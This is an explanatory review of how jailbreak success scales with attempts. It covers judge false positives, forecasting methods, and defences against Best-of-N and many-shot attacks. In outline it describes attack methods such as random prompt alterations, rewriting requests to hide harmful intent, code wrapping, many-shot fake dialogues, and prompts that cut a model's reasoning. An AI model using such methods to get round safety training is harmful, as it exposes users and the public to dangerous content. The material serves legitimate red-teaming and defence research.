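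The best option is to treat unbroken requests as censored observations, using only the fact that n attempts failed. In Feng and colleagues' method, a request with no successes contributes the factor B(α, β + n)/B(α, β) to the likelihood, which is the failure rate the Beta curve predicts at n attempts. Each unbroken request therefore shifts the fit towards a heavier tail of hard requests.

Censoring still cannot show whether any request is impossible. The Beta and log-normal distributions both spread the unbroken requests over small positive values of p and give no weight to p = 0, so curves fitted with either must eventually reach 100%, whatever the data.

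### The ceiling and how false positives hide it

Suppose a share z of requests is impossible for the attack, and the rest have a failure rate F₀(N) after N attempts. The failure rate for the whole benchmark is

F(N) = z + (1 − z)·F₀(N),

so success can never exceed 1 − z. On log-log axes, the failure curve flattens as it approaches z. This ceiling comes from the requests, unlike the plateau of a search that gets stuck.

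Now suppose the judge catches every harmful response but also flags each harmless one with probability f. An attempt goes unflagged only if it fails and the judge makes no mistake, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Over N attempts the second factor becomes (1 − f)^N for every request, so the failure rate according to the judge is

F_judged(N) = (1 − f)^N · [z + (1 − z)·F₀(N)].

The ceiling disappears because the expression now falls to zero. With f = 0.1%, the probability that the judge has counted an impossible request as broken after N attempts is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99.995% after 10,000.

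The table applies this to the earlier Beta example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, after making 10% of the requests impossible.

| Attempts N | True ASR, none impossible | True ASR, 10% impossible | Judged ASR, 10% impossible, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.7% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 66.2% | 69.5% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 86.2% | over 99.99% |

At 1,000 attempts, the judged rate is higher than it would be with a perfect judge and no impossible requests. The slope is also misleading, because a tester would see failures falling faster and faster while the true curve levels off. The true failure rate has an average exponent of 0.27 between 10 and 100 attempts and 0.24 between 100 and 1,000. The judged exponent rises from 0.31 to 0.63 over the same ranges.

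Missed successes distort the curve's shape less. If the judge misses a share m of harmful responses, each p shrinks to about p(1 − m). This shifts the curve to the right by a factor of 1/(1 − m) and leaves the exponent of a power law unchanged. A judge that misses 20% of successes makes the attack appear to need 1.25 times as many attempts. The exception is a judge that misses nearly every success on certain requests, which makes those requests look impossible.

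### Why late successes are the least reliable

False positives also make up a growing share of new successes as the attack continues. Under a power law, the average chance that the next attempt breaks a remaining request falls as b/N, while the chance of a false flag stays at f. The share of new successes that are false is therefore about

fN / (fN + b).

With b = 0.4 and f = 0.1%, this is 20% at 100 attempts, 50% at 400, 71% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. Impossible requests would raise these percentages further.

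Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in code generation. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, they had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked the passing programs with a much larger set of tests. The share of false successes rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks early and left the hard ones. They also scored each correct program as a gain and each false success as a loss. When the loss was four times the gain, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free.

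*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Human reviewers found more of these false successes on harder benchmarks. The errors inflated the share of problems with at least one correct solution (the counterpart of ASR@N) more than they inflated the accuracy of a single solution picked by a scoring model.

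### How accurate a judge must be

The judge's false-positive rate, f, must be below about 5 in a million to keep the chance of wrongly counting an impossible request as broken below 5% over 10,000 attempts. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 600,000 harmless responses without one false flag.

Most validation sets are far smaller. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreak conversations, compared its judge with people on 279 samples. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless ones and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones. The paper relates the judged and true success rates by

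judged ASR = (1 − m)·ASR + f·(1 − ASR).

This is correct for one verdict per request but does not account for repeated verdicts. At the measured false-positive rate of 9.6%, ten independent verdicts on harmless responses would produce at least one false flag 63% of the time.

The false-positive rate per attempt is usually much lower in a Best-of-N attack, where most responses are plain refusals. When Biroli added a constant false-positive rate to the barrier model, the best-fitting rate for the Granite judge was about 0.3% on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.01% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the rate varies between requests, and Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses on the 20 hardest requests for the 3B model.

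The mixture theorem applies to false positives as well as to real successes. If the false-positive rate f varies across impossible requests with a density proportional to f^(b−1) near zero, the judged failure rate after N attempts falls as N^(−b). A judge's mistakes could therefore produce a power law even if the model never gives a harmful response.

### What human reviewers found

Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and excluded 37 as unclear. The responses came from 4 million attempts on the 3B model. A response counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested harmful content, even in degraded form.

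| Judges' verdict | Responses in the run | Harmful among those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Granite only, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Granite only, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| HarmBench classifier only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither flagged | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After weighting by the size of each group, 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. The three harmful responses in 96 in the last row would correspond to about 120,000 in the full run, roughly four times as many as the two judges caught together. The estimate is rough, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 1% of the group, amounts to more responses than the judges caught. Strict judges may therefore lead to requests being listed as unbroken when an attack has succeeded.

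The number of unbroken requests depends strongly on the judge. After 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the counts were as follows.

| Model | Granite | HarmBench classifier | Both judges must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 25 | 43 |

Even in the strictest column, the 39 and 43 unbroken requests may all be breakable. The log-normal law assumes that every request can eventually break, yet with the values Biroli fitted to an earlier run under the same labels, it predicts about 45 and 46 unbroken requests. This agreement does not rule out impossible requests, because the law would also fit a few requests with p = 0 by treating them as part of its far tail.

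Hughes and colleagues relied on human review of every response still flagged after automatic filters had removed common false positives, such as responses of 50 words or fewer and those that only restated the request. Their published success rates should therefore contain few false successes, but the review could not find harmful responses that GPT-4o had not flagged.

Stopping at the first flag, even if reviewers later reject it, has the opposite effect and understates attack success. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the first flag is genuine is about p/(p + f). If f is 0.1%, a request with p = 0.1% would be recorded as broken only half the time, and one with p = 0.01% only 9% of the time. Without review, false flags can hide a real ceiling in the curve, but reviewing them only after the attack has stopped can produce a false ceiling.

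The problem goes beyond these two experiments. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four open models. People labelled only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. This test was unusually hard because the first judge had already flagged every response, so it does not measure how often judges wrongly flag ordinary refusals. Combining judges did not solve the problem because they often made the same mistakes.

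*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that, of the attacks on Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This treats each request as if it had only one flagged response. If a request has ten flagged responses and each independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. At the 2% precision that Biroli found for Granite-only flags on the hardest requests, that chance is 18%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Hard requests may need more than a hundred.

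### Whether late successes help an attacker

The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measure whether the model complied, so a response can count as harmful even if its instructions would fail. The paper also cites earlier work reporting that a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks contained invented or impractical information. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successes, although they describe most of their successes as comprehensive. Biroli cut responses off after 96 tokens, which is usually too short to show whether a set of instructions would work.

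If a fixed share u of harmful responses is useful, the curve for useful successes is the original curve shifted to the right by a factor of 1/u. At u = 10%, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts, but the exponent stays the same. The exponent changes if harmful responses to hard requests are less often useful. For example, if u is proportional to the square root of p, the chance of a harmful response, then the chance of a useful response is proportional to p^1.5 and the exponent falls from b to b/1.5, such as from 0.4 to 0.27.

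He and colleagues offer a partial way to measure this. They have GPT-4o score each attack's first successful response for how specific and convincing it is. Plotting these scores against the attempt number of each success would show whether late successes are vaguer than early ones, but not whether they are accurate, since a convincing answer can be wrong.

As with repeated agent runs, the attacker must also recognise the useful response among the others. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows how hard this can be, using maths problems given to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a scoring model selected the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

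### What would settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this by having people review late successes and unbroken requests. The attack would need to continue after every flag. Reviewers would then read the flagged responses to requests that first broke after, say, 1,000 attempts, without knowing the attempt number. If most late flags are genuine, the late rise is real, but if most are false and their share grows roughly as fN/(fN + b), the judge is producing much of the rise.

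For unbroken requests, a random sample of responses would almost never include a success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, so reviewers should read the responses that the judge scored as closest to harmful. Requests that still appear unbroken could then receive ten or a hundred times as many attempts, which would lower the upper limit on p but not prove that it is zero. Experts in each subject would also need to check whether the late successes are accurate enough to use.

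The review would be manageable for an experiment of the original size. In Hughes and colleagues' tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 24 requests first succeeded between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, and 35 never succeeded.

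## Which curve predicts budgets that were not measured

Suppose that in a test, 10 attempts per request all fail for 40% of requests, and 100 attempts all fail for 20%. The table extends these results to larger budgets using three formulas that each fit both measurements exactly.

| Attempts N | ASR, power law | ASR, 15% of requests impossible | ASR, rising exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
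| 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 84% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 85% | 99.4% |

Under the power law, the failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. In the column with impossible requests, failures on the other 85% of requests fall to a fifth with every tenfold increase. In the last column, the average exponent is 0.3 between 10 and 100 attempts and grows by 0.3 with each further tenfold increase.

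The three curves stay within five percentage points of each other between 10 and 100 attempts, so measuring that range more carefully would do little to distinguish them. Extending the test to 1,000 attempts would help more, because the curves predict that 40, 64 and 20 requests in a set of 400 would remain unbroken. At 10,000 attempts, they predict 50, 152 and 6 unbroken out of every 1,000.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

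Feng and colleagues tested their Beta law on the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge for which they had 10,000 attempts per request. To imitate a small test, they drew 100 of those attempts at random for each request, predicted ASR@1,000 and compared it with the value from the full data. They repeated this five times. Their most accurate version estimates α from the success counts and starts from the measured success rate at n attempts:

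predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

With 80% success at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, for example, it predicts 92% at 1,000.

The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The 1.66 matches the average of the 12 rows in the paper's results table, but the introduction gives 1.25. The paper's discussion of a figure for the same setting gives 1.8, compared with 9.4 for the baseline.

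The baseline is weak because it puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000. A straight-line fit of the kind Hughes and colleagues used is a fairer comparison. The Beta version had the lower error in both settings where Feng and colleagues compared them.

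Success at 1,000 attempts was above 98% in five of the 12 combinations, which left little room for error. In the other seven, the average error was 2.3 percentage points for the Beta version and 17.2 for the baseline. Errors in percentage points can look small even when the predicted failure rate is far off. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attacker Jailbreak-R1 reached 99.97% success and the prediction was 99.71%, so the predicted failure rate was about ten times too high.

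Nine of the 12 predictions were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias but do not explain it. A rising exponent would make the predictions too low, but so could a poor fit of the Beta distribution.

The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate τ:

N = n·((1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ))^(1/α).

Using 200 attempts per request, the estimates for reaching 95% success in three cases were 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, the largest of which is about 2.4 times the measured budget. When α is small, a small error in the measured failure rate causes a large error in the estimate, because the estimate involves the power 1/α. At α = 0.16, a 10% error in the failure rate changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8.

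Feng and colleagues have released the method as a Python package that also gives confidence intervals. The intervals in the paper allow for chance errors in α but assume that the Beta distribution is correct. They do not cover the kind of disagreement in the opening table.

### Why fitting a line to the curve can mislead

Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons why a straight line fitted to limited data on log-log axes predicts poorly. One is that all the points come from the same data, so their errors are correlated. For a single request, two successes in 100 attempts give estimates of 2% for ASR@1, 19% for ASR@10 and 75% for ASR@50. If a third attempt had succeeded by chance, the estimates would be 3%, 27% and 88%. Chance errors move the whole curve together, so a line can pass close to every point and still be in the wrong place.

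The points also differ in precision. If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, its true failure rate is 99% at N = 1 and 37% at N = 100. An estimate from 100 attempts has a standard error of 1 percentage point at N = 1 and 48 points at N = 100. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, treats the two points as equally reliable.

A power law may also hold only when the number of attempts N is large, while a small test measures small N. For example, if the failure rate is the sum of two power laws, F = 0.8·N^(−0.5) + 0.1·N^(−0.1), a single power law through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts 2.7% failure at 10,000 attempts, but the true value is 4.8%.

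Kazdan and colleagues compared prediction methods on harmful requests, maths problems and programming problems, for budgets of up to 1,000 attempts. Log-log regression did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. This is weaker evidence against Hughes and colleagues' law than it appears, because their law, −log ASR = a·N^(−b), keeps ASR below 100% for any N. The regression formula in Kazdan and colleagues' paper instead makes ASR itself a power of N, which must eventually pass 100%. The objections about correlated points and unequal precision apply to both formulas.

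The jailbreak results need some caution for another reason. The test used by Kazdan and colleagues needs thousands of recorded attempts on every request, but they credit the data to Hughes and colleagues, whose published attack stopped at the first success.

Their own method, like Feng and colleagues', fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts for each request. It uses each request once, allows the number of attempts to vary between requests, and gave the most accurate predictions across their models and datasets. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the estimated success rates into bins before fitting and consistently predicted too little success at large N.

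In a simulation with 64 problems, 256 total attempts and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error in predictions for 1,000 attempts was 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 for the direct fit. The direct fit had an advantage here because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution.

### Where to spend the attempts

A tester with a fixed number of attempts can divide them unequally among requests. Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. Easy requests soon succeed and stop receiving attempts.

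They support this rule with a calculation for the simple plug-in estimator. If the tester knew each request's success probability p, the most precise estimate of ASR@k would come from giving each request a number of attempts proportional to

√(p·(1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

To predict success at k attempts, the most measurement attempts should go to requests whose chance of success per attempt is p = 1/(2k). For a prediction at 1,000 attempts, these are requests that succeed once in 2,000 attempts. Requests that succeed once in 100 should get about 1/3,000 as many measurement attempts as these, because they will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. Requests that succeed once in 100,000 should get about a quarter as many as those at the peak, because they will probably fail in all 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the Beta fit.

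In one simulation by Kazdan and colleagues, attempts on half of the problems succeeded 30% of the time, and attempts on the other half never did. When every problem got the same number of attempts, the Beta fit did not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones and predicted too much success at 1,000 attempts. The rule of focusing attempts on the hard problems quickly brought the prediction close to the true 50%. It helped most when there were only a few very hard problems. When most problems were hard, it made little difference because few attempts could be moved from the easy ones. On the real datasets, the researchers could not clearly separate the rule's benefit from that of the better fit.

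Feng and colleagues studied a different choice, between more requests and more attempts per request. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. On the jailbreak data, the choice mattered less:

| Requests × attempts | Total attempts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 200 | 8,000 | 2.27 points |
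| 80 × 100 | 8,000 | 2.19 points |
| 159 × 50 | 7,950 | 2.15 points |
| 40 × 20 | 800 | 3.46 points |
| 80 × 10 | 800 | 2.98 points |
| 159 × 5 | 795 | 3.42 points |

(The paper labels these totals as about 80,000 and 8,000, but the rows multiply to a tenth of that.)

Spreading attempts thinly across requests is efficient only if the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution. Ten attempts can barely distinguish a request that succeeds once in 1,000 tries from one that succeeds once in 100,000, so the prediction at large N depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. A tester who doubts that shape should make many more attempts on the hard requests.

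### Predicting 10,000 attempts from 100 alterations

*Escaping Alignment* compares the fixed exponent with the rising one most directly. Biroli fitted the five-constant barrier model, the Beta law and a plain power law to results from up to 100 alterations per request, then compared their predictions with a separate run of 10,000 alterations. The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate beyond N = 100. An error of 0.3 means the predicted failure rate is off by a factor of two.

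| Target and judge | Barrier model | Beta law | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, HarmBench classifier | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HarmBench classifier | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

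The barrier model was the most accurate in every row. Under Granite's labels, its predicted failure rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta law. On the 7B model, the Beta law did no better than a plain power law under the two stricter sets of labels.

However, the barrier model had far more data than "100 alterations" implies. Biroli sampled 300 completions of each alteration, or 30,000 responses per request, while Feng and colleagues used 100 responses per request. A sample of 30,000 is large enough to measure the success rates of many requests that succeed much less than once in 100 attempts. The prediction therefore extrapolates far beyond the measured N, but less far beyond the measured range of difficulty. A tester with 100 responses per request would probably see larger errors.

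Biroli also fitted the models to a random half of the requests and predicted the other half. Under the stricter labels, the errors were 0.02 to 0.07 for the barrier model and 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta law. Under Granite's labels on the 3B model, they were 0.46 and 0.59, respectively, because one or two requests determined the end of each curve, and no smooth formula can predict how hard those requests will be.

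The margin was smaller on a second set of requests, from HarmBench. Biroli fitted the formulas to results from up to 50 alterations on the 3B model and predicted results up to 1,950. Under Granite's labels, the errors were 0.11 for the barrier model, 0.19 for the Beta law and 0.78 for the power law. Under the stricter labels, every method was within 0.04, but 86 or 135 of the 200 requests never succeeded, and almost any formula predicts well when the failure rate barely falls.

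### How the worst query grows with a deployment

These tests predict the result of more attempts at the same requests. A developer releasing a model also needs to know how bad the worst behaviour will get as the number of different queries grows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts this with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

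For each query, let p be the probability that one response shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three possible limits for the maximum of a large sample. The share of queries above a high score then falls exponentially:

log(share above ψ) = d − c·ψ,

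where c and d are constants. One query in n exceeds the score at which this share equals 1/n. Solving for that score gives ψ = (log n + d)/c. If Q(n) is the corresponding probability, converting back gives

−log Q(n) = A·n^(−1/c), with A = e^(−d/c).

This has the same form as Hughes and colleagues' law, but it describes the most dangerous query instead of the share of requests broken.

Suppose the top query in 100 has −log p = 20 and the top query in 1,000 has −log p = 10. Their success probabilities are about 2 in a billion and 5 in 100,000, so sampling each query once would almost certainly produce no successes. If −log p keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the top query in 10,000 succeeds 0.7% of the time and the top query in 100,000 succeeds 8% of the time.

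Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each small test. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. They read p directly from the model's output probabilities, which makes tiny values measurable but requires access to them. The targets were Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

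The table compares the forecasts with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Errors are in base-10 logarithms.

| Quantity | Extreme-value error | Normal-fit error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

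An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

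Jones and colleagues got better results in a more realistic test, where they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key information. Their predictions for up to 10,000 queries, based on 100 to 1,000 queries, had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest p in the small test as the prediction.

The forecasts were also used to decide which of two models should write attack queries, a cheaper one that could write many or a more expensive one that could write fewer. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two models' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

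The chance of at least one harmful response across n user queries has the same form as the single-request curve. If the queries are independent random draws and the model answers each once, that chance averages 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the mean of p over all possible queries. The curve's shape is therefore known, but p̄ is hard to estimate because rare, dangerous queries can dominate it. If one query in 100,000 succeeds half the time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including no such query.

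The poor results of the normal fit are not evidence against Biroli's log-normal law, because the fit makes −log p log-normal, whereas the law makes p itself approximately log-normal. Jones and colleagues also extrapolate towards the queries that are easiest to exploit, while the curve for repeated attempts depends on the hardest requests.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumption | Example of a tested extrapolation | Unsuitable when |
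|---|---|---|---|
| Line on log-log axes | The exponent stays constant beyond the measured range | 100 times the fitted N | The measured curve bends or comes from few attempts |
| Beta fit | Success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution | 100 times the fitted N on attack data, 250 times the attempts per problem in a simulation | Some requests are impossible, or most are either very easy or very hard |
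| Barrier model | Barriers are Gaussian across requests | 100 times the fitted N | The attack is not random alteration, or there are few completions per alteration |
| Extreme-value forecast | The highest scores have a Gumbel tail | 900 times the number of test queries | Deployed queries differ from test queries, or p has a ceiling |

Under the extreme-value formula, Q(n) approaches 100% as n grows. The barrier model instead caps the success rate of any alteration of a typical request on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 12%. If that cap is right, an extreme-value forecast for random alterations of one such request would eventually be too high.

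The standard Beta fit and the barrier model both eventually predict 100% success, so neither can produce the column with impossible requests in the opening table. Feng and colleagues give a version of their law with a fixed share of impossible requests but report no predictions from it. Kazdan and colleagues plot results for a similar model.

All of these methods assume independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, so none is designed to predict how a search attack's success grows with its steps. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that learn from earlier attempts. Two of the attackers in Feng and colleagues' test are trained models, but they write each prompt independently, so the results do not show that the Beta law can predict a search attack's success.

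The 11-attack comparison by He and colleagues shows that a power law with a fixed exponent can mispredict search-based attacks. A power law fitted to AutoDAN's average success rates at 10 and 30 calls predicts 50% at 100 calls, but the attack reached 44%. The same method predicts 71% for Rainbow Teaming, which reached 77%. The errors are about six percentage points in opposite directions, even though 100 calls is only about 3.3 times the largest budget used in the fit.

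A tester can still use a Beta fit for a search attack by counting complete, independent runs instead of steps. The fit can then predict the result of 100 runs from the results of 10, but not the effect of making each run ten times longer.

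## What defences and stronger models change

A defence can make every attempt less likely to succeed, lower the exponent, or block every attempt on some requests. Testing one attempt per request doesn't distinguish these effects. The table shows three defences applied to the earlier Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4), each of which cuts single-attempt success from 9.1% to 0.9%.

| Attempts N | No defence | Every p cut tenfold | Exponent cut to 0.037 | 90% of requests made impossible |
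|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 41% | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% | 12% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 74% | 19% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 89% | 25% | 10% |

Cutting every per-attempt success probability p tenfold only moves the curve to the right, so the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same result. With a lower exponent, each further gain takes more attempts. Halving the failure rate takes 5.7 times as many attempts at an exponent of 0.4 and 32 times as many at 0.2. A ceiling limits the success rate no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

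How a defence treats hard requests determines which of these effects it has. If a filter checks every response and misses a random tenth of the harmful ones, every p falls tenfold and the exponent stays the same. If the filter always blocks certain topics, it creates a ceiling. To lower the exponent, a defence must cut small values of p by a larger factor than large ones. For example, an attacker may have to pass two separate checks, each with probability p, so that p becomes p². If the share of requests with p below x was proportional to x^b, the share with p² below x is proportional to x^(b/2), because p² is below x when p is below √x. The exponent therefore halves. This happens only if the requests that are hardest to get past the first check are also the hardest to get past the second.

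### Training against many-shot attacks

In many-shot jailbreaking, the loss on a harmful answer follows a power law, C·n^(−b), where n is the number of examples in the prompt. A defence that doubles C multiplies the number of examples needed to reach the same loss by 2^(1/b), which is 4 when b = 0.5 and 1,024 when b = 0.1. Raising C can therefore protect a model with a short context window if b is small.

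Anil and colleagues tracked C and b while training Claude 2.0 models. Ordinary safety training raised C but did not lower b. They then trained models to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. C rose again, and b hardly changed. Combining the many-shot attack with another jailbreak lowered C, which would undo part of the gain.

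With 205 examples in the prompt, a warning placed before and after it cut attack success on deception requests from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not test how the warning affects ordinary use.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result in 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks that end in an appropriate reply, normal conversations and a few harmless pattern-learning tasks. In half of the attacks, the fake dialogue used invented labels for the user and the assistant, which an attacker needs if the model's host strips the real ones from user input.

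On a set of insulting replies, the slope of the log loss rose from −0.013 before training to 0.001 afterwards, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. With 48 examples in the prompt, two judges rated 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% after training. The slope was also no longer negative on two sets of harmful questions not used in training, but it stayed negative, at −0.011, on new questions from the one harmful set that was used. Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks from this set would start to work at about 256 examples, roughly four times what fits in the model's context window.

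They attribute the difference from the 2024 result mainly to the invented labels in their training data. The trained model could still learn a harmless pattern from examples, so the flatter curve did not come from a general loss of in-context learning. But they tested one small model with at most 48 examples, while Anil and colleagues saw the power law continue to hundreds of examples on larger models. The 2025 study shows that training can change the exponent, but not that the change would hold for much longer prompts.

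### Best-of-N against defended and reasoning models

There is less evidence on how defences change the Best-of-N curve. Hughes and colleagues jailbroke a model protected by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful text. In an online discussion of their paper, they said this defence changed the exponent "a bit" compared with Llama 3. The comparison is weak, because Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law in their data. They expected classifiers that screen inputs and outputs to change the slope much more, but had not yet tested this.

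They also reported that the attack succeeded on 69.2% of requests against OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. The measured success rate against GPT-4o mini passed 69% at roughly 150 attempts, so o1-mini took about 20 times as many to reach the same level. The curve for o1-mini resembled that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a lower exponent than GPT-4o mini's. But the two OpenAI models differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

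Random alterations do much worse against newer models at small budgets. In the 20-call tests by He and colleagues, Best-of-N succeeded on 7% of requests against GPT-5. A result at one budget doesn't show how success would grow with more attempts. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, that chance would be 0.36%, and 1,000 attempts would succeed on 97% of requests. If 7% of the requests were easy and the rest impossible, success would stay at 7%.

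A defence can also be strong against one attack and weak against another. A combined attack that rewrites the request, then alters it and wraps it in code, succeeded on 80% of requests against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 2% for Best-of-N. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 the combined attack succeeded on 46%, and leaving out the code wrapping raised this to 57%, perhaps because the model detects that kind of disguise.

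A red-team study of recent Claude models by AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found a similar contrast. Fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all confirmed successes came from attacks that rewrite the prompt after a refusal, usually within the first one or two rounds of rewriting. Further rounds added little, but this apparent plateau may reflect a limit of the attack method rather than of the models.

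### Longer reasoning as a defence

Defenders can also use more inference compute, by letting a model reason longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied both the attacker's resources and how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. In one set of tests, the models solved maths problems while the attacker inserted text to make them give a particular wrong answer. More examples or attempts helped the attacker, but at most fixed levels of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer. The same happened when the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

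Attack success did not always fall steadily as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, success rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

Longer reasoning had mixed results on harmful requests. It made the models' worst responses to a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks safer. But when an attacker model could rewrite the request up to 25 times, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the judge. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the question, so answering it no longer broke the rules, but the judge still compared the answer with the original request.

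They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them the level.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The average number of attempts per success doubled from the lowest level to the highest, which is a modest increase. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so chance could move it by about a fifth, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable. These averages can't show whether the exponent changed.

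The defence depends on the model using its reasoning budget. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that makes a model reason less, which made o1-mini much easier to attack than o1-preview. A provider can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, forcing each to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning had almost no benefit for plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

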